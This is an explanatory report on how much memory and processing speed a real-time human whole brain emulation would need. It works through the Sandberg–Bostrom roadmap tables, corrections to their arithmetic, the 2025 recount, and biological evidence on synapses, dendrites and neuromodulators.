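# The computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time

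## What real-time brain emulation asks of a computer

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model so that it behaves essentially like the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes the microscopy, neuroscience and computing this would require. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The main computing questions are how much memory the model would need and how fast a computer would have to be to run it at the speed of a living brain.

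### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain does most of its fast signalling through neurons, cells that hold a small voltage across their outer membrane. When that voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along a fibre called the axon to synapses, the contact points with other neurons, and at each one it slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

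A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use this count in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* but leave the entry for synapses open. The number of synapses is less certain, with common estimates ranging from 10^14 to 10^15. Sandberg and Bostrom use the higher figure in their calculations, though their list of earlier estimates includes one based on the lower. Because synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, any total that includes synapses also varies almost tenfold.

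### Emulation and simulation

A model can imitate what a brain does without working the way a brain works. To separate the two cases, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and that produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. From here on, this report uses "simulation" in a looser sense, for any run of a model of neural activity, whether or not it copies a particular brain.

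*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the long version of the same survey, gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

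Chaos is a problem for the strict definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow over time. If the brain is chaotic, no model could match it spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. This standard allows approximations that could reduce the computing power needed, though it is unclear how much approximation it allows.

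The rule f also depends on the level of detail at which the modeller describes the brain. At one level, the state is one voltage per neuron. A finer level divides each neuron into many short electrical compartments, each with its own voltage, and a still finer level adds the concentrations of molecules inside them. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants favoured levels from spiking neurons down to cell metabolism, while a few chose coarser or finer ones. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it an open question which level is needed.

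### One neuron, three time steps

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It treats the membrane as a leaky capacitor: input charges it, the charge drains away towards a resting level, and the cell fires on reaching its threshold. Between spikes its voltage V obeys

τ · dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + D

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ (tau) sets how fast the charge leaks, and D is the push from a steady input. A computer cannot follow this continuously. It advances the voltage in small slices of biological time, called time steps, of length Δt:

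new V = V + (Δt/τ) · (V₀ − V + D) + w · s

The last term covers a single synapse of strength w, where s is 1 if a spike arrived during the step and 0 otherwise.

In this illustration with round numbers, a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −55 millivolts, a τ of 10 milliseconds, a steady input of 20 millivolts and a synapse that adds 1 millivolt per spike. The time step is 1 millisecond. The neuron starts at −57 millivolts, and one spike reaches its synapse during the second step.

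| Step | V at start (mV) | Leak and steady input | Synapse | V at end (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −57.00 | +0.70 | 0 | −56.30 |
| 2 | −56.30 | +0.63 | +1.00 | −54.67: spike, then reset to −70 |
| 3 | −70.00 | +2.00 | 0 | −68.00 |

Without the synapse the neuron would have fired two milliseconds later.

The voltage V is a state variable, meaning that it changes as the model runs and the computer must store it from one step to the next. The resting voltage, the threshold, τ and w are parameters, which the computer stores and reads but never rewrites. If the synapse learns, however, w changes during the run and becomes a state variable with its own update rule, which requires extra arithmetic. A brain emulation could hardly do without synaptic change. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a model that lacks it to a confused mind that cannot form new memories.

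Each step of the example takes five operations: a subtraction, two additions, a multiplication and a comparison with the threshold. An arriving spike requires one more addition. Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron models, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, also gives five operations per millisecond for integrate-and-fire. It gives 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through the cell's ion channels. Neither figure includes synapses or the branching shape of the cell.

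### Storage and processing speed

Two products give the size of the computer:

storage = number of variables × bytes per variable

processing speed = number of updated parts × update cost × steps per second

The memory requirement is given in bytes and covers the model's parameters as well as its state variables. The speed requirement is given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure for numerical work. It depends on the number of operations needed to advance each part of the model by one time step.

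For 86 billion copies of the example neuron, these formulas give 344 gigabytes of memory to store the voltages at 4 bytes each, and 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s to update them a thousand times per second. Storing one 4-byte strength for each synapse takes 400 terabytes to 4 petabytes, more than a thousand times the memory used for the voltages. Performing a single operation on every synapse at every step would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

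It need not do that if the synapses stay fixed between spikes. Suppose that each neuron fires once per second on average, and that the program touches a synapse only when a spike arrives there. The synaptic work then falls a thousandfold, with the same spikes as the result. Sandberg and Bostrom, following a 2007 review of simulation software by Romain Brette and colleagues, accordingly split the cost per second of biological time into two terms:

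(neurons × update cost ÷ time step) + (neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × cost of delivering one spike)

With 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries per second. Assuming an update takes more computation than a delivery, updates account for most of the total. Synapses whose own state changes at every step also need updates, and these would outnumber the neuron updates 10,000 to one.

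The length of the time step depends on biology and on numerical accuracy. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which spikes arrive, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it prudent to resolve time more finely than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Models of spiking neurons therefore tend to take between 1,000 and 10,000 steps per second of biological time. A step one-tenth as long requires ten times as many updates but the same amount of storage, so an error in the time step affects the estimate of processing speed but not the estimate of memory.

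### What "real time" adds

A slow emulation still computes the right states in the right order. If its simulated body and surroundings slow down with it, nothing inside the model differs from a run at full speed. Slowness becomes a problem when the emulation has to interact with the outside world or when somebody is waiting for the result.

The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) defines it as wall-clock time divided by the time that passes in the model. A factor of 1 is real time, 10 is ten times slower, and 0.1 is ten times faster. The paper distinguishes this from "speedup", which compares the same calculation on one processor and on many, so a program with a huge speedup can still run far slower than the brain.

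An emulation running 1,000 times slower than real time would take more than eight minutes to give an answer that takes a person half a second. It could not hold a conversation or keep a robot body upright, since the body would fall long before the correcting signal reached its legs. A year of experience would take a thousand years to compute. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, divide scientific uses in the same way: robotics and other closed-loop uses need real-time simulation, while studies of learning and development, which unfold over hours and days, benefit from simulation faster than real time.

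The processing formula divides by the real-time factor. An emulation with a factor of 1,000 runs 1,000 times slower than real time and needs a thousandth of the FLOP/s, but it needs the same amount of memory. Someone with enough memory could therefore run a slow emulation well before computers were fast enough to run one that people could talk to.

*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of real time. In "mean" real time, a whole run takes no longer than the biological time it covers. In "true" real time, the machine processes all the spikes of each step before the next step is due, so a step that covers 0.1 milliseconds of biological time must be finished within 0.1 milliseconds. A computer that keeps up on average may still fall behind when network oscillations bunch spikes together. These delays hardly matter for a recorded experiment, but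 they do matter for an emulation that controls a body.

Published real-time factors also leave out some work. Senk and colleagues time only the phase in which the model's state advances, after the program has built the network and the activity has settled. The timings in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) generally exclude copying the spikes to the host computer. Both conventions make sense for comparing machines, but an emulation holding a conversation would have to move signals in and out continuously, so a benchmark result of exactly 1 would probably not be enough.

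### Moore's law and three kinds of progress

Any forecast of when such a machine will exist needs a rate of improvement, and most writers use Moore's law. Strictly, this is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows tenfold in about six and a half. People often use the name for any steady gain in computing, which obscures differences that matter here.

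More transistors let a chip do more things at once. A faster clock finishes each operation sooner, which speeds up even programs whose steps must run in order. A lower price buys more machines for the same budget. For decades all three improved together, but clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly track computing power per dollar. That is a sensible measure of what a project can afford, but it does not show that a thousand cheap processors can finish one time step of a brain emulation in a tenth of a millisecond.

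### The four uncertainties

Sandberg and Bostrom apply the two formulas at a range of levels of detail and conclude that a large computing system could feasibly hold a human brain model in working memory within the foreseeable future. They write that reaching real-time performance "appears to be a more serious computational problem". In an earlier chapter, they expected even early emulations to run close to real time, because researchers pick model sizes that suit their machines. That reasoning holds for research models, but researchers can't choose the size of a human brain.

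They also call the speed estimate the more uncertain of the two, for four reasons. The first is that nobody knows how many states the model must include. The evidence on this is biological, such as recordings that test whether the branches of a neuron compute on their own, or measurements of how much information a synapse has to store. Published models of synaptic learning range from a single number per synapse to networks of more than 30 interacting substances.

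The number of operations needed to update those states is the second unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that algorithmic shortcuts, which produce the needed behaviour with fewer operations, might cut this number drastically. Izhikevich's two-variable neuron model reproduces most of the firing patterns in his comparison with 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1,200. Modelling experiments are needed to find out whether such savings would hold in a whole brain. In these experiments, researchers run detailed and simplified versions of the same cell or circuit and compare the spikes.

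The third source of uncertainty is the assumption that hardware will improve at the pace of Moore's law and no faster. Historical records of speed, price and energy use bear on this assumption, as do the physical limits on heat and miniaturisation. Sandberg and Bostrom defend their rough counts of brain parts by arguing that a tenfold error shifts the date of emulation by only about five years. If hardware growth slows, the same error would shift the date further, and the first two uncertainties would matter more.

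The last is the interplay between better processors and more of them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that graphics chips could bring gains of several orders of magnitude if brain models can run on them efficiently. The most direct evidence comes from timing large simulations on different machines and with different numbers of processors. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues judged that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian-scale simulation were memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, ahead of raw processing power. If they are right, a machine could have all the FLOP/s the formula requires and still run slower than real time, because its processors would spend much of each step waiting for data.

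## Estimates made by counting parts: storage and processing compared

Sandberg and Bostrom counted the brain's parts and concluded that processing speed is a harder problem than storage. They defined eleven levels of detail, from a few hundred brain modules to quantum states. They applied the storage and processing formulas to a human brain at each level, then used trends in hardware prices to find the first year in which $1 million would buy a large enough machine.

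Only levels 3 to 10 have totals for both storage and processing. A level 2 model, which records the wiring between 100,000 brain regions, would fit in 30 megabytes, but Sandberg and Bostrom give no processing total for it, and no totals for the quantum level. They also leave out the simulated body, which they expect to take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and its surroundings, which they expect to take several times 10^14 FLOP/s. They describe their counts as order-of-magnitude estimates and call them "quite debatable".

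### How much each level stores

| Level | Parts in a human brain | Bytes per part | Memory (terabytes) | Year, for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections among 10^8 groups | 5 | 50 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections among 10^11 neurons | 8 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^16 (10 variables in each of 10^15 compartments) | 1 | 10,000 | 2019 |
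| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 (100 small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments) | 1 | 10^6 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 (1,000 proteins and small molecules per compartment) | 1 | 10^7 | 2034 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 (10 states per protein) | 1 | 10^8 | 2038 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 (100 states or locations per protein) | 1 | 10^9 | 2043 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 |

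At levels 3 and 4, the parts counted are connections, because these far outnumber the cells. Each level 4 connection takes four bytes to identify the neuron at the other end and four for state variables. At level 5, each neuron has 10,000 electrical compartments, about one per synapse, and each compartment has ten one-byte variables. Memory therefore rises by only a quarter between the two levels, from eight bytes per connection to ten bytes per compartment.

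Some of these storage estimates are slightly low. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion targets, so a plain address for each of 10^11 neurons would need a fifth byte. Shorter codes for nearby cells might avoid this, and a fifth byte would add only an eighth to the total. The level 5 entry includes no bytes for the wiring, and adding the four-byte addresses from level 4 would bring it to 14,000 terabytes.

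Storing each variable in one byte matters more, because a byte can hold only 256 values. Zanichelli and colleagues assume four bytes in their count. Using four bytes would raise the storage needed for level 5 to 40,000 terabytes and, on Sandberg and Bostrom's memory trend, delay level 5 by about three years.

The running model is much smaller than the scan used to build it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete electron-microscope image of a human brain would take 10^9 terabytes, or 100,000 times the memory of the level 5 model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate two to three times as much for an image at 10-nanometre resolution. A project would have to store those images while tracing the neurons, but the emulation would not need them in working memory.

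### How much each level computes

Sandberg and Bostrom use two price trends to estimate when the processing requirement will be met. The optimistic estimate assumes that the processing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputers, while the cautious one assumes 6.4 years for the same gain, based on commodity computers. For memory, they use a single figure of 4.8 years.

| Level | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
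|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | 1,000 (stated per millisecond) | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

From level 4 to level 5, the processing estimate rises ten-thousandfold, while the memory estimate rises by a quarter. A compartment takes no more memory than a synapse, but it takes much more computation to update, and the model has to update it more often. From level 3 to level 9, the memory estimates span about seven orders of magnitude and the processing estimates fifteen.

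At level 5, $1 million buys enough memory 14 years before it buys enough processing if processing follows the supercomputer trend, and 49 years before if it follows the commodity trend. At level 6, the gaps are 15 and 58 years. Level 4 is the exception on the supercomputer trend, with memory and processing both becoming affordable in 2019, but on the commodity trend processing becomes affordable 23 years after memory.

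Whether the storage and processing dates coincide at level 4 also depends on the budget. For a $1 billion project, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 14.4 years from the storage dates and 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. Storage at level 4 then becomes affordable around 2005 and processing around 2008. In their trends, memory prices fall more slowly than supercomputer prices, so a thousandfold larger budget brings the storage date forward by more years.

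The projected dates for memory and processing are easy to confuse. A draft posted on an online forum, citing the roadmap, said that computers would be able to emulate a human brain as a spiking network by 2019, or with its metabolites and neurotransmitters by 2029. A commenter pointed out that 2029 is the date for memory. The processing date at that level is 2044, even on the optimistic trend, so a 2029 computer could store the model but not run it in real time. The draft's 2019 date was unaffected because both tables give that year for level 4.

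Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if electrophysiology is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Their supercomputer trend gives 2033 for $1 million, which leaves some room for error. Their commodity trend gives 2068 for the same budget and 2049 for $1 billion. Emulations of smaller brains would come earlier. A mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, so if cost follows synapse numbers, a $1 million mouse emulation would become possible at the same hardware prices as a $1 billion human one.

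### Checking the multiplication

Most rows in the processing table multiply out correctly, but level 4 does not. Its entries are 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, whose product is 10^19 FLOP/s, but Sandberg and Bostrom print 10^18. The printed total would be right if each connection took one operation per step. Counting neurons instead of connections does not explain the difference, since 10^11 neurons would give 10^15.

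Level 5 is harder to check because its units are unclear. The update cost is "10^3 FLOPS per ms per compartment", next to 10,000 steps per second. This allows at least three totals:

- 10^21, if the 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond of one compartment;
- 10^22, if they cover one step of one compartment, with ten steps in each millisecond;
- 10^23, if they cover one step of one state variable, with ten variables in each compartment.

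The lowest total is the best supported. It uses the units as written and agrees with Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which already includes all the time steps within that millisecond. The printed 10^22 therefore seems to include the short time step twice. From level 6 onwards, Sandberg and Bostrom count 1,000 operations per step for every state variable. The same convention would give 10^23 at level 5, so some of the thousandfold rise between levels 5 and 6 comes from a change in what they count.

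A tenfold change in the processing estimate moves a date by 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and 6.4 years on the commodity trend. Depending on the reading, level 5 would become affordable between 2029 and 2037 on the faster trend and between 2062 and 2074 on the slower one, which are small ranges compared with the decades between levels. The factor matters more at level 4, where 10^19 FLOP/s moves the supercomputer date from 2019 to about 2023. This removes the exception, so storage becomes affordable before processing at every level from 4 to 10 on both trends. If the level 5 total stands, the increase in processing from level 4 to level 5 also shrinks from ten-thousandfold to a thousandfold.

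Later writers have repeated the printed totals. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines, lists 10^18 and 10^22 with their dates. This matters little to readers who need only a rough exponent, but someone sizing a machine at level 4 could end up with a tenth of the processors required.

Mixing up units can change an estimate by much more than a factor of ten. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, estimates that a fruit fly brain would need 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. He calculates about 10^9 synaptic events per second, from 135,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and ten spikes per second, then multiplies by 1.2 million FLOP/s, the computing power needed to run one Hodgkin–Huxley *neuron*. Multiplying by the number of neurons instead gives 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, several thousand times less. Collins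 wants neurons with many compartments, and about 7,400 per neuron would give his original figure, but he does not derive it that way. His conclusion that emulating the fly brain was within reach of existing supercomputers holds with either number.

### Processing per byte

Dividing the processing total by the memory total shows why the two problems separate. When both totals count the same parts, the number of parts cancels:

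FLOP/s per byte = update cost × steps per second ÷ bytes per part

A mouse model therefore has the same ratio as a human model at the same level, and an error in the number of synapses does not change it. The ratio depends only on the number of operations per update, the time step and the size of each variable.

Zanichelli and colleagues list the American supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), a ratio of about 320 FLOP/s per byte. The last column below is calculated for a machine with the same ratio and just enough memory to hold the model, running at its peak rate. Real programs run below peak, so these figures are best cases.

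| Level | FLOP/s per byte | Speed on a machine balanced like El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | faster than real time |
| 4, as printed | 125 | faster than real time |
| 4, recalculated | 1,250 | 4 times slower than real time |
| 5 | 10^6 | 3,000 times slower |
| 6 to 8 | 10^7 | 30,000 times slower |
| 9 | 10^9 | 3 million times slower |
| 10 | 3 × 10^16 | 10^14 times slower |

Memory is the limit if a model needs less than 320 FLOP/s per byte, because a machine large enough to hold it has more processing power than it needs; above that ratio, processing speed is the limit. At level 5 the ratio could be ten times smaller or larger, depending on how one reads the units, and the processors would still be hundreds of times too slow. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that speed is the more serious problem therefore holds from level 5 down. For spiking neurons, whether it holds depends on the factor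 of ten in their arithmetic.

The ratio rises below level 8 because the time step gets shorter. Sandberg and Bostrom use the same update cost, 1,000 operations, for an electrical compartment, the concentration of a metabolite and a single molecule, which looks more like a placeholder than an estimate for each case. The number of steps per second grows from 10^4 to 10^15 because single molecules move and collide very quickly.

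Running the emulation slowly cuts the processing requirement, which saves money up to a point. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, halving the speed roughly halves the cost while processing is the main expense, but slowing down further saves little once memory costs more than processing. The piece reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the slowest emulations worth running would go at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. The range is wide because it depends on the ratio of processing to memory, which varies greatly from level to level.

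### The 2025 recount

Zanichelli and colleagues made another estimate using different models. They counted the operations in standard neuron and synapse equations, following a method by Skocik and Long, and multiplied by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal. Their simple version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. Their more complex version divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and has synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They assume 16-bit arithmetic and 32-bit state variables.

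Neither version can form lasting memories, since both leave out long-term changes in synaptic strength. Both also omit glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits. The estimates cover running a finished emulation and exclude the computing needed to fit its parameters to data. Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general figure for how much computing this fitting requires, but they expect it to be substantial in some cases.

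For a mouse, they estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. With about 70 million neurons, the whole brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. They note that a single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), can calculate that fast but holds only 288 gigabytes. Memory would therefore determine the number of processors needed, which is four to seven for a mouse. The ratio of processing to storage is 20 to about 130 FLOP/s per byte, close to the printed values for levels 3 and 4, even though the upper figure comes from a model with Hodgkin–Huxley compartments.

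The human estimates are more demanding. If the program updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human brain to need a very large cluster, but one no more powerful than xAI's Colossus. As first built, with 100,000 GPUs, Colossus could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. For memory, they think the five-compartment version would need a cluster close to Colossus in capability. They calculate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the processing requirement by several orders of magnitude.

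The mouse range appears to be based on updates driven by spikes. At four bytes per variable, 15 kilobytes holds 3,750 variables. Updating each one 10,000 times per second, even at one operation per update, would take almost 40 million FLOP/s, about ten times the top of the range. Applied to 86 billion human neurons, the same range gives roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. El Capitan's nominal speed and memory exceed these requirements. The calculation assumes that human neurons need no more computation or memory than mouse neurons, and it ignores delays in moving data between processors.

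Schons, who led the 2025 survey, gives somewhat wider ranges in two popular accounts. *Building Brains on a Computer* puts a simple neuron at 1 to 100 kilobytes and 1 to 10 million operations per second. It estimates that the simplest mouse simulation would take about 20 GPUs and a human one 20,000. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* repeats the per-neuron ranges but calls storage and computing needs "open-ended".

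Separate storage estimates for a human brain at roughly the spiking level agree fairly well. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate is 8 petabytes, and the range scaled up from the mouse is 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates roughly 2 petabytes, based on about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. It allots more space to each synapse than Sandberg and Bostrom do, but assumes about a sixth as many synapses.

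Processing estimates agree less well than storage estimates. AI Impacts uses a different method, which starts from how fast the brain passes signals along its connections. It converts this speed using the typical ratio of communication to arithmetic in computers, and gets 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That nearly matches the scaled-up mouse range, but the match may be a coincidence, because AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio as computers.

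The contrast is sharpest for a mouse modelled with electrical compartments. Scaled down by a factor of a thousand, the 2008 human figures for level 5 are 10 terabytes and 10^19 FLOP/s. The top of the 2025 range is about 2 terabytes and 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the memory figures differ fivefold and the processing figures by a factor of about 36,000.

Most of that factor comes from the number of compartments per neuron, which was 10,000 in the 2008 count and five in the 2025 count, a 2,000-fold difference. The 2008 count also includes about 12 times as many operations per compartment per second, and the rest of the factor comes from the number of neurons. Memory differs much less because synapses account for most of it in the 2025 count, and a neuron with five compartments still has thousands of synapses.

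Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" as long as the necessary level of detail is unknown. For example, they say the 2008 estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, but this range omits the estimate of 10^43 for single molecules. Their storage range, 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits, differs at both ends from the 2008 table, where levels 3 and 10 come to 4 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^27 bits.

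They also say that five compartments fall well short of full realism and that highly detailed models might need hundreds per neuron. With 500 compartments per neuron, the processing needed for a human brain would rise about a hundredfold, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Ten four-byte variables per compartment would add 20 kilobytes to each neuron's 30, so memory would rise by only about two-thirds.

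## Biological evidence on how many state variables are needed

Estimates of computing power differ mainly in what they count, and only biological evidence can show which count is right. Most of the evidence shows that some process exists in the brain and affects neurons, but a process needs its own state variable in an emulation only if it changes during the run, affects what neurons do later and cannot be worked out from the variables already in the model. If a hormone's level barely changes during a run, a fixed parameter is enough. If a quantity always follows from the membrane voltage, the program can calculate it when needed, and if it fluctuates at random, a random number generator may be able to replace it.

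### Synaptic strength

How finely an emulation must store each synapse's strength depends on how precisely the brain sets it. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated that precision from anatomy in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), since larger synapses are stronger. They reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus and measured 287 complete spines, the small bulbs on a neuron's receiving branches (dendrites) where many synapses sit.

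Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have then experienced the same activity, so a precise learning mechanism should make them the same size. In 17 such pairs, seven of them from two other animals, the sizes nearly matched. The typical standard deviation within a pair was 8.3 per cent of the mean, while spine volumes in general varied 60-fold. If neighbouring sizes lie two standard deviations apart, so that their distributions overlap by about 31 per cent, the number of distinguishable sizes is roughly

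1 + ln(60) ÷ (2 × 0.083) ≈ 26

Twenty-six sizes can hold log₂(26), or 4.7 bits of information.

Later studies suggest that this result may not hold across the brain. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits with a different statistical method, but they reanalysed the same tissue, so this was not an independent replication. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, studied another part of the hippocampus and could distinguish only 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after they induced lasting changes in the synapses, they could distinguish 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits.

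Synapse sizes in mouse visual cortex may fall into even fewer distinguishable levels. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) describes the size of synapses between neurons of one type as the sum of a two-valued variable and a continuous one. When two synapses joined the same two cells, their two-valued parts were highly correlated, but their continuous parts were not. The continuous part may therefore be mostly random drift, in which case the synapses' shared history would determine about one bit of each one's size. This doesn't directly contradict the hippocampal finding, because the hippocampal pairs shared a dendrite as well as an axon.

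Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that synapses with a few discrete strengths can store about as much as continuous ones when each neuron has about as many synapses as real neurons have. This result applies to networks that learn with discrete synapses, so rounding off the synaptic strengths in an existing brain could still damage its memories.

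All these figures fit easily into one byte. At 4.7 bits each, 10^15 synapses would take about 590 terabytes. But the bits measure how finely to store one variable and leave open how many others a synapse has. The rat data hint at one more. Synapses often fail to release their chemical transmitter when a spike arrives, so a precise strength requires averaging over many spikes. If p is the chance of release, reaching a variation of 0.083 takes at least

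n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

spikes. With p = 0.5 this is about 145 spikes, or 2.4 minutes at one spike per second, and with p = 0.1 it is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes. If Bartol and colleagues are right that synapses average in this way, each must keep some running record of recent activity, and a model that learns with the same precision would need at least one slow variable to hold it.

### Short-term change and learning

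Many synapses also weaken or strengthen temporarily when spikes arrive in quick succession. The effect outlasts a single spike but fades sooner than long-term learning, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence of its role in hearing, movement and the filtering of signals over time. Modellers usually represent it with one to three extra state variables per synapse. The roadmap's storage estimate for spiking neurons includes four one-byte state variables per connection, which is just enough for the synapse's strength and three short-term variables. A learning rule that also required a record of recent spikes at each synapse would need more space.

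Nobody has tested a whole-brain emulation with and without short-term synaptic change. The reasons to include it are its known effects on circuits and the modest amount of memory it needs, one to three petabytes for 10^15 synapses.

It is harder to count the state variables needed for long-term learning. The simplest rules strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides fire together, and they need to store only the synapse's strength. Rules that depend on the timing of spikes also need some record of when the spikes occurred. Sandberg and Bostrom think that models with strength alone are very likely too simple, and that a handful of state variables per synapse would cover most observed learning. They leave open whether the full chain of chemical reactions behind learning must be modelled.

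The number of state variables also depends on how long the emulation has to run. Some dendritic spines change within hours or days, although most last for months, and dendrites grow and retract over months. A few regions of the adult brain still produce new neurons, but these take more than a week to have an effect. An emulation that only has to work for a few days could probably leave out new neurons. One that has to accumulate years of memories would probably have to model changes in the wiring as well as in the strengths of synapses.

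### Dendrites and ion channels

A point neuron adds up its inputs in one place. Real dendrites have ion channels, and inputs that arrive close together on a branch can produce an effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that some dendrites in slices of human cortex produced electrical pulses that were strongest when the input just reached threshold and weaker when the input was stronger. Such a branch can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive-or that a standard point neuron cannot perform.

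This is good evidence against replacing each such cell with one simple point neuron. It is weaker evidence that each cell needs thousands of compartments, because a few connected point neurons can compute exclusive-or and a few compartments might reproduce the dendrite's behaviour. Recordings from slices also cannot show how often a person's brain uses the operation. A 2006 review that Sandberg and Bostrom cite concluded that models with few compartments can perform most single-cell computations known to be biologically relevant, except possibly some nonlinear dendritic processing. Collins nevertheless expects even insect emulations to need biologically realistic dendritic processing.

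The number of state variables per compartment depends on its ion channels. Standard models use at least two for each type of current, to describe how far its channels have opened. At two per current, a compartment with four currents, a voltage and a calcium concentration has ten state variables, which matches the roadmap's estimate for electrophysiology. Humans have at least 143 genes for voltage-gated channels and related proteins, and channels can combine the products of several genes. But many variants differ only in speed or sensitivity, which a model can store as parameters. New variants therefore add more to the work of measuring a brain than to the number of variables per compartment.

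### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across a whole region. The largest group is the neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. In 2008 researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that about 50 more remained to be found, based on the number of receptors in the human genome with no known partner. They consider it probably crucial to model all of these interactions, because modulators affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most brain models still left out neuromodulators by 2025.

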